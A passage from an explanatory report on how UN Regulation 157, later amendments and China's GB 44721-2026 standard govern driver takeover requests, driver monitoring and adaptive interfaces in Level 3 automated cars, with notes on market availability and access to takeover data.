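with the speed in metres per second. That gives 12.1 seconds at 60 km/h, 13.5 at 100 km/h and 14.5 at 130 km/h. A car that slows during the 10 seconds can make the request somewhat closer to the exit. All three are longer than the Delft rule would give a typical driver, and longer than the 12 seconds that Gomaa and colleagues recommend at most.

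For unplanned events, such as roadworks or a fallen load, the car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. The Delft formula would sometimes delay the request by a second or two, which this requirement doesn't allow.

### Monitoring under Regulation 157

The car must also check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or an input to the controls, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It must also issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

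If a driver falls asleep, the car might wait 30 seconds before warning them, another 15 before asking them to take over, and another 10 before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. A manufacturer can shorten the first two intervals.

Blinking and head movements show only that someone is awake, so a driver absorbed in a film passes the check. The standard is stricter at handover. If the driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car may hand over only after also confirming that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. The force needed to override the car's steering must also depend on signs of attention. The regulation therefore already requires some adaptation to the driver, but this concerns when the automation gives up control, and the request itself can stay the same.

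### Amendments and a broader UN regulation

Amendments since 2023 do not seem to have changed the takeover times. Governments unanimously adopted one on lane changes and the system's status after the engine starts, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025). Another amendment, on using the system in more than one country, goes to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

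A broader UN regulation on automated driving could change much more. Hua and colleagues describe a 2025 draft that covers Level 3 and above and puts less weight on detailed technical requirements and more on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that the car is safe. Manufacturers would also have to report on safety after launch. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it has approval under the broader regulation. A manufacturer might then be able to defend its own takeover sequence, but would need better evidence than experiments on adaptive interfaces have produced so far.

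### How much an interface may adapt

Under Regulation 157, an adaptive interface can generally do more than the minimum for a particular driver, but not less.

| Adaptation | Under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| Longer warning before a planned handover | Allowed |
| Waiting for a break in the driver's task | Only before a planned handover |
| Giving 8 seconds' warning of a hazard detected 12 seconds ahead | Not allowed |
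| Escalating sooner for a distracted driver | Allowed |
| Dropping the sound for a driver who is watching the road | Only if a haptic warning replaces it |
| Moving the request to a head-down display | Only if a signal near the driver's line of sight also changes |
| Stopping sooner because the driver seems asleep | Only after a severe failure, though the car may slow down |

Designers have the most freedom with early notices for planned handovers, which come before the legally required takeover request and have no fixed form. A silent message can serve as an early notice but not as the request itself. For unplanned events, the only gap between a mild and a strong signal is the 4 seconds before the request escalates, slightly less than the 5 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found best between their two spoken messages.

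An interface that switches between signals could comply with the regulation and still go against the guidelines' advice on consistency, which calls for standard symbols and stable colour meanings. MEDIATOR's compromise, a fixed sequence with variable timing and strength, would satisfy both.

Manufacturers use different takeover signals. According to Hua and colleagues, Honda's steering wheel lights turn orange and blink when the driver has to take over, while Mercedes uses red lights, a chime and a tightening seat belt. Regulation 157 requires the visual signal to change at the takeover request, for example by blinking or changing colour, but doesn't specify a colour. Someone who rents a different make of car may have to learn a new signal, even if neither car has an adaptive interface.

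### China's standard

On 4 August 2026, China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which is due to apply from 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. As 蔺 reports, Level 3 cars must be able to monitor whether the driver can take over. The automation must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver, and manufacturers must explain to buyers what the system can't do and when the driver's role changes.

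Manufacturers have to run simulations, track tests and road tests during development, and an independent laboratory then confirms the results. 蔺's account includes no minimum warning time, so it is unclear whether Chinese rules will leave designers more freedom over timing than Regulation 157 does.

Sensors that meet the requirement to monitor a driver's ability to take over may not be accurate enough for an adaptive interface to choose between two kinds of takeover request. Detecting that a driver is asleep or out of the seat is easier than distinguishing a phone from a book.

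### Level 3 on the market in late 2026

By August 2025, three manufacturers had sold cars with Level 3 systems, all for heavy traffic on divided highways. Hua and colleagues list Honda's system in Japan, which worked at up to 50 km/h, and the Mercedes and BMW systems, which worked at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes also sold its system in California and Nevada. If a driver ignored the request to take over, the Mercedes waited 10 seconds, stopped in its lane and called the emergency services. Honda's car could move to the shoulder before stopping.

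These cars were much slower than those in the experiments, most of which simulated speeds of 100 to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 35 metres to stop, compared with 163 metres at 130 km/h. Good results in traffic jams would therefore be weak evidence about handovers at motorway speed.

No American crash report up to June 2025 involved the Mercedes or BMW systems. The reports don't give the number of takeovers, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

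Mercedes and BMW have since withdrawn from Level 3 for now. Autohaus reported in November 2026 that driver assistance systems are taking on more of the driving and that robotaxis are spreading. Neither replaces the lost evidence, because drivers using assistance systems have to watch the road throughout and a robotaxi has no driver to take over.

China, by contrast, conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025 and now has a standard that manufacturers can build to. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told 蔺 that Level 3 should reach large-scale use between the second half of 2026 and 2027. Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* reports that Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027, although none of its models in Europe or North America offers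 it.

The first large set of data on takeovers by ordinary owners will therefore probably come from China. If 1,000 cars each handed over control three times a week, they would produce 30,000 takeovers in ten weeks. That would be enough to estimate how often drivers respond late or miss a request. With two versions of the software, manufacturers could also compare an adaptive request with a fixed one.

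Limited access to data is a bigger obstacle for researchers than the number of cars. Regulation 157 requires a car to carry a data recorder that lets investigators reconstruct the interactions between the automation and the driver, and the automation can't start unless the recorder works. Researchers can learn from these records only if manufacturers or regulators share them. The reporting duties in the draft UN regulation would help, especially if they covered late and missed takeovers as well as crashes.
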